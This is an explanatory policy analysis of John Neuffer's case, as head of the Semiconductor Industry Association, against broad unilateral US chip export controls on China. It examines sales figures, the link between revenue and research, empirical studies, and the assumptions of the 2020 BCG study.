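# John Neuffer's argument that broad, unilateral chip export controls weaken the US chip industry

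## What Neuffer argued, and what he meant by broad and unilateral

John Neuffer led the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main trade group of US chipmakers, from January 2015 until the end of September 2026. During those years the US government greatly widened its restrictions on selling chips, and the machines that make them, to China. Neuffer accepted that some restrictions were necessary, but argued that broad ones imposed by the United States alone would reduce American chipmakers' sales and research money, send their customers to foreign suppliers, and weaken the US industry and eventually the country's security.

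Before leading the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), Neuffer spent more than seven years at the Office of the US Trade Representative, working on Japan and Asia-Pacific trade, and then ran global policy for another technology lobby, according to the biography that the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018) sent to Congress with its written testimony. SIA represents 99% of the US chip industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of non-US chip firms, according to its *John Neuffer to Retire as SIA President and CEO* (2026). Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chip designer AMD, chaired its board in 2026. Neuffer's job was to speak for companies that lose revenue when Washington blocks a sale, although a rule that binds only Americans may send business to some of SIA's foreign members. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, reported that Michael Robbins, the head of a trade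 group for drone and robotics makers, had been chosen to succeed him from 1 October 2026.

### How the controls work

An export control is a government rule that forbids or requires a licence for selling certain goods or technology abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for commercial products with possible military uses. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use.

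The Entity List names foreign organisations that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, and anyone who wants to sell them items under US jurisdiction needs a licence. By October 2025 it held more than 3,000 names, according to comments the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) filed on a rule extending such restrictions to affiliates at least half owned by listed parties. SIA's standing complaint is that allied governments have no equivalent list. A Chinese company that loses its American supplier may still be able to buy a similar part from a Japanese or European one.

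The foreign direct product rule covers goods that never enter the United States. A chip made in Taiwan can fall under US jurisdiction if the factory used certain US technology or software, or equipment derived from such technology. In its comments on new controls, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) counted nine versions of the rule in the regulations as of January 2023. Washington can attempt this because, according to the Georgetown research centre CSET, the United States and a few democratic allies are the only producers of advanced chips and of many of the inputs for making them.

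### The five premises

Neuffer made his argument in letters, interviews and short press statements, so readers have to piece it together from several of them.

1. China is the largest market for US chipmakers. "It's our biggest market," Neuffer told Bloomberg in an interview that appeared in the South China Morning Post's *China still a ‘huge market’ for US chip companies despite risks*.
2. Sales there pay for research in the United States. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Export Control Rule Changes* (2020), Neuffer said that sales of non-sensitive commercial products to China "drive semiconductor research and innovation" at home.
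3. Controls make customers buy elsewhere. Writing to congressional leaders about a bill on AI chips, Neuffer (2025) warned that customers around the world could turn to foreign competitors because of the "perceived unreliability of U.S. supply".
4. The lost sales strengthen rivals. Neuffer's phrase, in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), was "ceding strategic markets to our competitors".
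5. A weaker chip industry harms national security. In the same August 2020 statement in which he tied Chinese sales to US research, Neuffer called that research critical to America's economic strength and national security.

Sales fund research, research leads to better products, and better products bring in more sales. SIA and the Boston Consulting Group, which studied the question for SIA in 2020, call this the "virtuous cycle". SIA's 2023 comments describe how a control might break it. Companies outside the control earn the income that American companies forgo, spend it on research, and out-compete them. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claims that customers will find other suppliers and that those suppliers will grow on the proceeds. If no other supplier fills a lost order, the American chipmaker still has less money for research, but no competitor has yet gained on it.

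Neuffer instead wanted narrow controls that allies share. In the summary of its 2023 position in EMSNow's *SIA Comments*, SIA borrows the slogan "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. In the comments themselves, SIA asked BIS to license civilian sales wherever a comparable foreign product was available if allies would not adopt controls similar to certain of the new US ones. For the 2025 affiliates rule, SIA proposed that BIS restrict only the affiliates of particular listed companies, where there was evidence that those companies were passing controlled goods along.

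### From Huawei to the Chip Security Act

SIA already held this position in September 2018, when it asked a House subcommittee for controls "properly tailored to national security objectives" and adopted by all major chip-producing nations. In much of that testimony, SIA complained about China, citing pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology, theft of trade secrets, and an estimated $90–100 billion of state support for Chinese chipmakers. SIA wanted the US government to confront China over these practices while American companies kept selling there.

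In May 2019 the Commerce Department moved to put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, on the Entity List. Neuffer first responded cautiously, asking for transparency and industry input in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Escalation of U.S.-China Trade and Technology Tensions* (2019). A later statement, published in Semiconductor Digest, said that some items could still lawfully go to Huawei, but warned that, in the longer term, restrictions on commercial sales in major markets "will erode the competitiveness of the U.S. semiconductor industry".

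Neuffer's responses to two Huawei rules in 2020 best show what he counted as broad. In May, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's own designs. Neuffer said in Semiconductor Digest that this might disrupt supply chains but seemed "less damaging" to US industry than the "very broad approaches previously considered". On 17 August, BIS dropped the condition about Huawei's designs. The rule then covered any chip that a foreign factory made with the relevant US technology, including off-the-shelf products, if Huawei had a part in the transaction. Neuffer spoke of "broad restrictions on commercial chip sales" and "significant disruption", and said the administration had suddenly abandoned its support for a narrower approach.

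In October 2022 the US extended its controls from one company to all of China, limiting the country's access to advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. In its unsigned *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022), the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) asked only for targeted implementation in collaboration with international partners. Jimmy Goodrich, then SIA's vice president for global policy, was more critical. *Semiconductor Export Restrictions Could Harm U.S. Companies, Industry Says* (McGarry, 2022) quotes him telling a panel that, until allies joined, the rules would encourage the "de-Americanization" of intellectual property and supply chains. Neuffer gave his Bloomberg interview after these rules, as the Biden administration prepared to solicit bids for its chip-factory subsidies. His point there was simply that American companies "need to play in that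 market".

The wording that best sums up the argument comes from two Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) statements that do not carry Neuffer's name. *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (17 July 2023) criticised "overly broad, ambiguous, and at times unilateral restrictions". Three months later, after BIS tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2023) said that "overly broad, unilateral controls" push overseas customers to look elsewhere. Neuffer ran SIA when it issued both statements, so they presumably reflect his position.

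The same caution applies to "design out", the common term for replacing US parts or tools with non-US ones to avoid depending on US permission. SIA used the phrase in its regulatory comments of January 2023 and April 2025. Neuffer comes close to the idea in his signed letter of September 2025, where he writes of customers who "look to foreign competitors".

In 2025 and 2026 his targets changed. In January 2025 he said he was "deeply disappointed" by the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that the Biden administration issued days before leaving office. On 30 July he discussed cross-border tensions in the chip industry on a call hosted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), but the published summary doesn't give his view on export controls. In the September letter he opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have required companies wanting to export advanced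 chips to certify that no American buyer was waiting for them. He objected that it would extend restrictions to more than 140 additional countries and to chips for gaming consoles. In March 2026 he opposed the Chip Security Act, which would have required new security mechanisms on the chips themselves. He said in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that such mandates risked "undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". By then he was less concerned about losing China than about customers in other countries seeing American suppliers as unreliable.

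### Testing the two words

Neuffer didn't define "broad", but he used it fairly consistently for controls that cover ordinary commercial products or whole countries, as opposed to narrow controls limited to a list of sensitive items or military users. SIA defined "unilateral" in 2023 as "U.S.-only". The usual example of the opposite, a multilateral control, is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which some 40 nations coordinate their controls on arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. According to an opinion piece that CSET republished in part, Wassenaar members agreed unanimously in December 2019 to add some 50 points on chips and chipmaking equipment. SIA also uses "plurilateral" for a deal among the few countries that make the product in question.

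Neuffer called the August 2020 Huawei rule broad because of the products it covered, even though it concerned only one customer and its affiliates.

It is less obvious whether the rule was unilateral. The US government acted alone, but the rule also bound foreign chipmakers that relied on US technology. If "unilateral" means that suppliers in other countries remain free to sell, the label fits badly, because Huawei could not simply order from Taiwan instead. SIA still calls such rules unilateral. In its 2023 comments, it conceded that they close the gap with foreign suppliers "somewhat", but argued that they work only while foreign companies keep using US tools and software, which gives those companies a reason to stop. SIA wrote that foreign firms could replace some of these inputs overnight but would need many years to replace others.

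This is a reasonable reply, but it changes the argument. Under such a rule, the American chipmaker loses the sale, but many of its foreign rivals cannot take it either, at least for a while. The rule creates pressure to find substitutes for US tools and software, rather than directly for the chips of the companies whose Chinese revenue Neuffer was defending.

The AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in eighteen trusted countries faced few obstacles. China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained under existing restrictions. Every other country got a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined computing power, after which BIS would refuse further licences by default. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) pointed out in its comments that India had the same quota as Luxembourg, and that Poland and Czechia,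 both NATO members, were not in the trusted tier.

Geographically, this is about as broad as a control can be. BIS and SIA disagreed about how broadly it covered products. BIS said the rule addressed only the starkest risks at the frontier of AI and left the vast majority of AI technology alone. SIA called that "simply incorrect" and said the rule caught mainstream computing products, including older chips already used in gaming, education and agriculture. The rule exempted smaller orders, up to 26.9 million units per buyer per year, but SIA expected faster chips to make that ceiling obsolete quickly.

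The rule was plainly unilateral, and SIA pointed to Alibaba and Huawei as cloud providers already expanding abroad. China's place as the largest market is irrelevant here because the rule left controls on China unchanged, and the sales at risk were in countries such as India and Poland. Neuffer's objection to the rule therefore depends on the claims about unreliable supply and growing rivals.

In practice, companies never had to comply with the scheme, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, that it would not enforce it. The rule was still legally in effect a year later, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from GAO, Congress's audit office. Commerce did not formally repeal it until November 2026, as Gayed (2026) reported in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.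 According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS replaced it by restoring the earlier licence requirements and extending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying purchases by US-headquartered companies. The replacement covers fewer countries but is still unilateral, and it took effect seven weeks after Neuffer had left.

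### What security is worth

SIA bases the national security premise on the armed forces' need for chips. Its 2023 comments quote defence bills from both houses of Congress that described US leadership in semiconductors as critical to economic growth and national security. If research shrinks along with revenue, the military will eventually depend on an industry that is no longer ahead. SIA adds that a control can fail to keep technology from its target, because the target can buy it from a foreign company instead. This second claim holds only where a comparable foreign product exists.

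Defenders of the controls can accept that American companies lose money and some market share and still think the controls are worthwhile. Feith (2026) argued to the Senate Banking Committee that computing power is likely to decide the contest with China over AI, and that China's best AI chips are falling further behind, in significant part because of US and allied controls. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House panel that selling China cutting-edge AI chips was like selling the Soviets rockets during the moon race (Bloomberg Law, *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China*, 2026). Not all of the technology industry sided with SIA. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic strongly supported the diffusion rule and asked the government to strengthen it.

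Neuffer and McGuire agree about allies more than the argument's tone suggests. In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McGuire (2025) complained that the Netherlands and Japan had not fully matched US controls on chipmaking equipment, and that the gap moved market share away from American firms. Neuffer could have made the same complaint, but they disagree about what to do while allies' controls remain weaker. SIA would have the government license civilian sales that a foreign competitor could make anyway. McGuire would bring allies' controls up to the US level and extend the equipment restrictions to all of China.

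Neuffer did not claim to settle that. "It's up to the government to determine what national security priorities are," he told Bloomberg, and SIA's job was to make sure officials knew the commercial cost. An estimate of that cost cannot by itself show that a given control is a mistake, because the answer also depends on how much the control improves security, and Neuffer left that question to others. But he did make a judgement about security in his September 2025 letter, which told Congress that limits on some of the chips in the GAIN AI Act did not seem to address a national security risk.

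## How much US chipmakers sell to China, and whether those sales pay for research

US chipmakers' annual sales to China in 2017 and 2018 came to $5.9 billion, $49 billion or $66.4 billion, depending on what counts as a sale to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association gave the lowest and highest of these figures in its September 2018 testimony to Congress. In the main text, it said China accounted for about a third of world chip sales in 2017 and US companies supplied a little over half of that, or $66.4 billion. In a footnote, it put direct US chip exports to China at $5.9 billion.

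The two figures differ so much because many US companies design chips at home and pay factories in Taiwan or elsewhere to make them. A chip shipped from Taiwan to an assembly plant in China earns money for its American designer but doesn't appear in US export statistics, because it never passes through the United States.

The $49 billion figure comes from Varas and Varadarajan's *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, the 2020 BCG study that SIA commissioned. They counted only purchases by Chinese device makers, companies based in China that design electronic products and choose the chips for them. These companies bought $109 billion of chips in 2018, or 23% of world demand. US firms supplied $49 billion of that, earning 22% of their revenue from it. Counting the chips in every device made in China, whoever designed it, raises China's share to 34%, or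 roughly the $160 billion that people often quote.

### Which count fits which question

Suppose a contractor in China assembles an iPhone using a radio chip that an American company designed and a Taiwanese factory made. SIA's regional statistics would count that chip under China, where the contractor receives it, while BCG would count it under the United States, because Apple chose it.

| What one counts | China's share of world demand | US companies' sales | Where the iPhone's chip appears |
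|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exports from the United States | – | $5.9 billion (2017) | Nowhere |
| Chips sold to electronics makers in China | About a third (2017) | $66.4 billion (2017) | China |
| Chips bought by Chinese device makers | 23% (2018) | $49 billion (2018) | United States |
| Chips in devices sold to users in China | 23% (2018) | – | Wherever the phone's buyer lives |

BCG's count is the best guide to what US companies might lose if Washington puts Chinese firms on the Entity List, or if other Chinese firms switch suppliers because they fear being listed next. Apple has no reason to drop an American radio chip because Huawei is on the list, and if Apple moved its assembly to India, the chipmaker would still have the order.

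The larger SIA figure fits a ban on all chips entering China, at least until companies could move their assembly plants. The October 2022 controls fall in between, since they depend on both the destination and the buyer. If Beijing banned American phones and computers, the count by final user would matter most. The export figure is useful for studying the trade balance but is of little use for research budgets, because it leaves out chips made in Taiwan, whose sales also help pay for engineers in California.

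The choice of count makes a large difference to Neuffer's argument. SIA's 2018 testimony implies total US chip revenue of about $190 billion. Sales of $66.4 billion would be roughly a third of that, compared with 22% on BCG's count.

### China's share has been falling

By SIA's broader count, China is still a huge market, but its share of world chip purchases has fallen. It was 31.4% in 2022, according to *Collateral Damage*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In 2024 China bought $185.1 billion of the $630.5 billion of chips sold worldwide, or 29%, according to SIA's *2025 Factbook*. A later page of the factbook gives 24%, but that appears to be the share of the rest of Asia. US companies had 50.7% of the Chinese market in 2024, which works out to about $94 billion, or 29% of their worldwide sales.

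Chip sales in China grew by 17.3% in 2025, more slowly than in the Americas or the rest of Asia, according to I-Connect007's *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025*. That would bring China's share of world sales down to about 27%. 凤凰网's *刷新历史纪录！全球芯片Q3销售额破3.47万亿元* (2026) reported from SIA's data that sales in China in September 2026 were 124.9% higher than a year before. World sales rose faster, by 146.8%, according to EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026), so China's share had probably fallen to about a quarter.

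Neuffer's claim that China was the industry's "biggest market" has also become harder to defend. SIA still calls China the largest single-country market, but the Americas region bought more in 2024, at $195.1 billion, and then grew faster. SIA attributes China's decline since 2022 to export controls on high-value chips and stronger growth elsewhere.

### From sales to research

An advanced chip costs about the same to design whether the company sells one million or a hundred million. If a design costs $1 billion and the company sells 50 million chips, it has to recover $20 of that cost on each one. If it loses a tenth of its sales, that rises to about $22. A company with more customers can therefore charge less or keep more profit, and has more to spend on its next design, which sustains the virtuous cycle of sales and research.

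US chip companies have historically spent 17% to 20% of their revenue on research and development, compared with 7% to 14% at companies elsewhere, according to Varas and Varadarajan. The US industry also had about 15 times the revenue of China's in 2018, so it would have had about 15 times the research budget even if both had spent the same share. It could not have reached that size by selling only in the US, which accounted for less than a quarter of world demand.

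Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 18% of it, or $1.8 billion, on research. A new export control then costs it a tenth of its revenue. If it still spends 18% of revenue on research, its research budget also falls by a tenth, to $1.62 billion. To keep spending $1.8 billion, it would have to raise that share to 20% and accept lower profit or spend less on other things.

Even if a company cuts research in proportion to its lost sales, it still has to accept lower profits or make other cuts. US chipmakers' gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 62% in 2018. At that margin, a company that loses $1 billion of sales loses $620 million in gross profit, and the research cut saves only $180 million.

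A profitable company that still has buyers for its next product has good reason to keep its engineers, because a late or inferior product could drive those buyers away too. It can accept lower profits for a while, or borrow, to keep paying them. A company with thin margins has less choice. If the loss of sales looks permanent, even a rich company may cut research, because a new design is worth less when fewer people can buy it. Varas and Varadarajan also considered a harsher possibility, in which companies cut research by more than the fall in revenue to protect returns to shareholders.

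The dot-com bust offers examples of both responses. US chip sales fell steeply in 2001 and 2002, but SIA says that research spending did not fall at the same rate, and sales soon recovered. But the combined revenue of three North American telecoms equipment makers, Lucent, Nortel and Motorola, fell by 45% between 2000 and 2005. They kept spending 12% of revenue on research, so their research budget fell from $12 billion to $6.7 billion, and European competitors eventually bought them, according to the BCG study.

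The share of sales that US chip companies spend on research has also changed a lot recently. In 2024 they spent $70.0 billion on research, or 22% of sales. For 2025, *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026) puts research spending at $76.8 billion and sales at $425 billion, a ratio of about 18%. The ratio fell because sales rose by a third and research spending by only a tenth. From 2001 to 2024, sales grew by 6.7% a year and research spending by 7.5%, so the two do grow at similar rates over the long run, although this doesn't show which drives the other.

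Multiplying lost sales by a fixed percentage is therefore a risky way to calculate the research lost to export controls. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from ITIF, another Washington think tank, argues that lost Chinese revenue reduces research and employment. But ITIF modelled a hypothetical break with the whole Chinese market, not the more limited controls in force.

### What happened to companies under controls

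In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to American suppliers when the US government restricted their Chinese customers. They collected the dates on which the government added Chinese organisations to the Entity List and two related lists, and used supply-chain records to identify the US companies selling to them.

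They first looked at the share prices of 156 suppliers around listings between 2010 and 2022. In the 20 days after an announcement, the suppliers' shares returned on average 2.5% less than a standard model of stock returns predicted. That shortfall came to $857 million per company, or about $130 billion in total.

They then compared affected suppliers with similarly sized companies in the same industry that also exported to China, over the three years before and after a listing. Relative to the others, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. Their operating profit as a share of assets fell by about a quarter from its usual level. Banks also cut their term loans to these suppliers, by almost half on the study's estimate, and charged higher interest. So a company that wants to borrow to make up for revenue lost to export controls may find it harder to get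 a loan.

Part of the damage came from the suppliers ending more relationships, and starting fewer new ones, with Chinese companies that were not on any list. The authors report that new relationships fell by 60% to 68%, but their published coefficients imply about 40%. The suppliers did not make up for these losses with new customers at home or in allied countries within three years.

The $130 billion is a loss in the companies' market value, not in their revenue, and it covers many industries besides chips. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* attributes it to the October 2022 chip controls, which is wrong because the estimate pools 250 events over more than a decade.

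Andreas Schumacher's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, published by CSIS, reached a more reassuring conclusion. Schumacher used investor calls to sort the 30 US and allied companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index by whether the 2019 Huawei listing or the October 2022 controls had affected them. He then compared their research spending in the two years before and after each event.

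After the Huawei listing, affected and unaffected companies both raised research spending by about 30%. Patent filings rose by 21% at the affected companies and 12% at the others. After the October 2022 controls, the affected companies raised research spending by 68% and the others by 27%. It was too early to compare patents for that period. Schumacher found no call in which managers reported that controls had reduced innovation.

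Schumacher's results do not show that the controls helped. The October 2022 rules targeted advanced chips for AI data centres, and he notes that the companies selling those chips also gained most from the AI boom. He adds that government subsidies, close ties with leading customers and large existing profits may also have protected research. He chose companies that were in the index in September 2024, which would leave out any that had declined and dropped out by then.

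Both studies can be right, because a company can lose revenue, profit and market value and still protect its research. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending at the affected suppliers, and their summary, *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), suggests that controls hurt short-term profits more than long-term investment opportunities. But capital spending means buildings and machines, and they did not measure research. Schumacher measured research but did not study revenue. So neither study shows whether losing Chinese orders led to smaller research budgets, and a window of two or three years is too short to see whether a company's later products suffered.

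### What the AI boom can and cannot show

World chip sales reached $517.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 24.1% from the previous quarter (Chen, 2026, *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*). The revenue and profit of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, have multiplied since the AI boom began, so a shortage of money is probably not limiting its research.

The controls may have cost chipmakers revenue despite this growth. Suppose a company sells $20 billion of chips to China and $80 billion elsewhere. Sales elsewhere double while a control cuts sales to China in half, so total revenue rises from $100 billion to $170 billion. If sales to China would also have doubled without the control, revenue would have been $200 billion, so the control cost the company $30 billion in revenue.

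That calculation assumes that the company could have made the extra chips, but in 2026 many could not. 凤凰网 reported that SK Hynix and the American company Micron had already sold their whole year's output of high-bandwidth memory, which AI servers need. A company with a waiting list can sell the chips from a blocked Chinese order to the next customer and lose little revenue, at least until the shortage ends.

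The boom counts against the idea that controls have already pushed the US industry into decline. US companies had 53.4% of world chip sales in 2025, their highest share since 1984, according to LaRocca, and they spent a record amount on research. But the growth has been uneven. In 2024 world sales of memory chips rose by 79%, while sales of analog chips fell by 2% and those of microcontrollers, the small chips that run products such as washing machines and car windows, fell by 22%. A microcontroller company that has lost its Chinese customers cannot use Nvidia's profits to pay for its research.

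## The 2020 BCG study and how far its numbers can be trusted

In March 2020 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) estimated what restrictions on sales to China would cost US chipmakers. Keeping the restrictions then in force would cost them $36 billion a year, or 16% of their revenue. Decoupling, a complete halt to technology trade between the two countries, would cost $83 billion, or 37%. SIA commissioned the study, but in it BCG calls itself "wholly responsible" for the analysis and conclusions.

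More than half of the $36 billion comes from an assumption about how Chinese customers would behave. The $83 billion is the cost of a ban that the United States has not imposed.

### How the model works

Varas and Varadarajan divided the 2018 chip market into 32 product lines, such as image sensors and graphics processors. For each line, they estimated how many chips went into each of seven kinds of device and which region the companies designing those devices were based in. From this they estimated that Chinese device makers bought $109 billion of chips.

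BCG then had to work out how much of that came from US companies. No complete public data exist on who sells which chips to Chinese firms, so BCG mostly assumed that a supplier's share in China matched its share worldwide. It made some adjustments for home markets, for example by assuming that Chinese chipmakers sell only to Chinese customers. This method gave a US share of about 45%, so the $49 billion of US sales to Chinese device makers is an estimate.

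Next came the rules for replacing US chips. In the model, a company on the Entity List has to replace all of them. A Chinese company that is not on the list can choose, and its choice depends on who else makes the product:

- If at least one non-US supplier has 10% or more of the world market, the company replaces 50% to 100% of its US chips.
- If no single supplier is that large, but the smaller ones together have at least 10%, it replaces 30% to 40%.
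- If US companies have more than 90% of the world market, it replaces none.

Suppose unlisted Chinese phone makers buy $1 billion of a radio chip from American companies. If one foreign company also has 15% of the world market, the American suppliers keep $300 million to $500 million of those sales, because BCG assumes customers want a second supplier. If several foreign companies each have that share, the Americans could lose all $1 billion.

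In the last step, the virtuous cycle runs in reverse, as US companies cut research because their revenue has fallen and then lose customers outside China to rivals with better products. These further losses are largest for products that need a lot of research and have lost many Chinese buyers.

### The two scenarios

BCG also estimated what would happen if the US added no restrictions and China pursued Made in China 2025, its plan to buy more chips from domestic companies.

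| | 2018 | China's plan alone | 2020 restrictions stay | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US share of world chip sales | 48% | 43–46% | 40% | 30% |
| US revenue | $226 billion | $205–220 billion | $190 billion | $143 billion |
| US research spending | $40 billion | $36–39 billion | $30–35 billion | $16–28 billion |

BCG expected the 2020 restrictions to do most of their damage within two to three years, with Chinese suppliers taking about half of the lost sales. It predicted that after decoupling, South Korea would probably overtake the United States as the largest supplier within a few years, and China might lead in the long run.

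The headline losses of 8 and 18 percentage points compare US companies' market share in each scenario with their share in 2018. But China's plan would have gone ahead anyway, and BCG expected it alone to reduce their share by 2 to 5 points. The 2020 restrictions therefore account for only 3 to 6 of the 8 points, and decoupling for 13 to 16 of the 18. The restrictions would cost US companies $15–30 billion more in revenue than China's plan alone.

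### Where the losses come from

| Change in US revenue | 2020 restrictions stay | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese device makers gain or lose ground to foreign ones | –$1 billion | +$4 billion |
| The ban itself | –$8 billion | –$62 billion |
| Customers switch voluntarily | –$19 billion | 0 |
| Research cuts lead to further lost sales | –$8 billion | –$25 billion |
| Total | –$36 billion | –$83 billion |

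In the first scenario, the ban costs US companies $8 billion, and Chinese customers' voluntary switching to other suppliers costs more than twice as much. US companies could still sell about $41 billion of chips to Chinese firms outside the Entity List, but BCG assumed that these customers would move nearly half of that business as a precaution.

If they switched only half as much, and the losses from research cuts shrank in proportion, the total would be about $24 billion. With no voluntary switching, it would be about $12 billion.

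Neuffer's third premise is that controls make customers buy elsewhere. BCG's model assumes this, so the study calculates what would follow if customers reacted this way and can't be evidence that they do.

### Testing the assumptions

BCG's rules for judging whether foreign suppliers could replace US ones take little account of price, quality or factory capacity, though BCG called them moderate. In an average product line, US sales to Chinese device makers were about 10% of the world market. A foreign supplier that only just met BCG's threshold would have to double its output to replace all of those sales.

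BCG also said that Chinese customers had established alternatives for 73% of the chips they bought. That figure covers 23 product lines, but elsewhere in the study BCG counts only 18 in which any non-US company has 10% of the world market. The other five seem to qualify because of Chinese suppliers with as little as 2.5%. For lines with only small alternative suppliers, BCG assumes in the main text that customers replace 30% to 40% of their US chips, but in the appendix it assumes that they replace none.

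BCG modelled a stricter ban than the real one. It assumed that US companies would stop all sales to firms on the Entity List, wherever they made the chips. The 2019 rule let them keep selling chips made abroad if no more than 25% of the content was American. BCG considered its version a good approximation, based on estimates for some individual products.

The larger research cuts, 25% in the first scenario and 60% in the second, are based on a target for shareholder returns. US chip revenue had been growing by 10% a year. If it started to fall, BCG reasoned, companies would need higher profit margins to give investors the return they require, and would cut research to get them. But BCG's own account of the virtuous cycle implies that companies that made such cuts would lose future customers, which would hurt shareholders. In BCG's telecoms example, companies kept research at a constant share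 of revenue even as their sales collapsed.

BCG's milder estimates of the fall in research spending assume that research stays a constant share of revenue, and they may be too low. On that assumption, if revenue falls by 16% or 37%, research spending should fall by the same percentages, but the study gives 13% and 30% without explaining the difference.

Later events conflicted most with BCG's assumption that Asian and European chipmakers could keep using US design software and manufacturing equipment, and could sell to China without restriction. The August 2020 Huawei rule and the October 2022 controls stopped many of them from making some of the sales BCG expected them to gain. Washington also pressed the Dutch government to stop the toolmaker ASML from delivering machines to China, according to the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024).

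BCG was also optimistic about Chinese chipmakers. In its decoupling scenario, they quickly go from supplying 14% of Chinese demand to 40%, despite losing access to US design software.

The study's only direct evidence of harm is that the leading US chip companies reported a median fall in revenue of 4% to 9% in each of the three quarters after the Huawei listing. But world chip sales fell by about 12%, from about $474 billion in 2018 by BCG's count to $418 billion in 2019 according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Costs of U.S.-China Economic Decoupling*, a fact sheet drawn from a 2021 study. US revenue would therefore probably have dropped even without controls.

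### Why the ban costs more than the sales

In the decoupling scenario, the ban costs $62 billion, more than the $49 billion of chips that US companies sold to Chinese device makers. One reason is that the ban also stops sales to foreign companies that assemble their products in China. Another is that BCG included customers in other countries that "would also end up decoupled from the US".

The study doesn't name those countries or divide the extra $13 billion between the two groups. It assumes that moving assembly out of China costs nothing, so Apple, for example, could presumably keep buying American chips for phones assembled in India. The unnamed countries would then account for most of the $13 billion. But the appendix describes a ban on sales to Chinese device makers only.

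At most $49 billion of the $83 billion is therefore lost sales to Chinese device makers. The rest comes from other customers and from the assumed effects of research cuts.

### Published criticism

Outside critics have written little about the study by name, and most of its weak points are visible only in its own tables and appendix. Layton (2020) did criticize it in *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security*, a paper for China Tech Threat, which campaigns against Chinese technology suppliers. Layton objected that the model has no counterfactual, because it leaves out the market share that US companies might lose if they kept selling technology to China and Chinese firms copied it.

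The objection is partly right. BCG included a case without new restrictions, but took the growth of Chinese chipmakers in that case from analysts' forecasts. BCG didn't examine whether access to US technology would make them grow faster. The objection matters more for chipmaking tools, the subject of Layton's paper, than for the finished chips in BCG's model.

Layton also argued, in reply to the toolmakers' trade association, that companies can pay for research with revenue from any country or with government money. That is true, but they first have to find the replacement revenue. The American suppliers in the New York Fed study still had not found it three years after their customers were listed.

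In a later China Tech Threat paper, *Maintaining U.S. Leadership in Semiconductors and Countering China’s Threats*, Ferry and Layton (2021) did not discuss the March 2020 study, but they praised a different BCG study, on chip manufacturing, as "well-researched".

China Tech Threat may also have had commercial interests behind it. Dell and the memory chipmaker Micron backed the group, according to Bloomberg's *Dell Micron Backed a Group Raising Alarms on Rivals China Ties* (2024). Layton's paper called for the US to put two Chinese memory chipmakers, YMTC and CXMT, on the Entity List, which would help Micron. Layton told Bloomberg that the group does not disclose its partners because the Chinese government targets people and companies that disagree with it. John Strand, the group's other founder, said in NOTUS's *Are America’s Tech Companies Fanning the Flames of Anti-China Sentiment?* that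 Dell and Micron were not paying clients of his firm and that he and Layton never changed their positions for clients. The point about the counterfactual could still be right despite Micron's interests, as could BCG's arithmetic despite SIA's money.

### The forecast and what happened

BCG expected the US share of world sales to fall from 48% to 40% within three to five years if the restrictions stayed in place. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *New Report Highlights Strength of U.S. Semiconductor Industry and Continued Challenges* (2021) still put the share at 47%. It had risen to 50.4% by 2024 and reached 53.4% in 2025, according to LaRocca.

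US companies' chip revenue also rose, from $208 billion in 2020, according to comments from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2021), to $318 billion in 2024 and $425 billion in 2025. BCG had forecast revenue of $190 billion. It had also forecast research spending of $30–35 billion, but US companies spent $56 billion in 2024 by ITIF's count and $70 billion by SIA's.

The industry as a whole did not decline as BCG had forecast, but this does not show that the controls cost it little, because neither of BCG's scenarios came about. Washington went well beyond the 2020 restrictions without cutting off all trade, and some of the new rules also applied to foreign competitors.

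BCG also based its projected losses on the size of the market in 2018, before the AI boom. Market share is therefore a fairer test of the projections than revenue, but the boom distorts share too, because it raised demand for graphics processors. US companies had over 90% of that market in 2018, and BCG assumed no voluntary switching there. It expected most of the switching in phones, computers and consumer electronics. American suppliers could have lost many of those customers while Nvidia's sales pushed up the overall US share.

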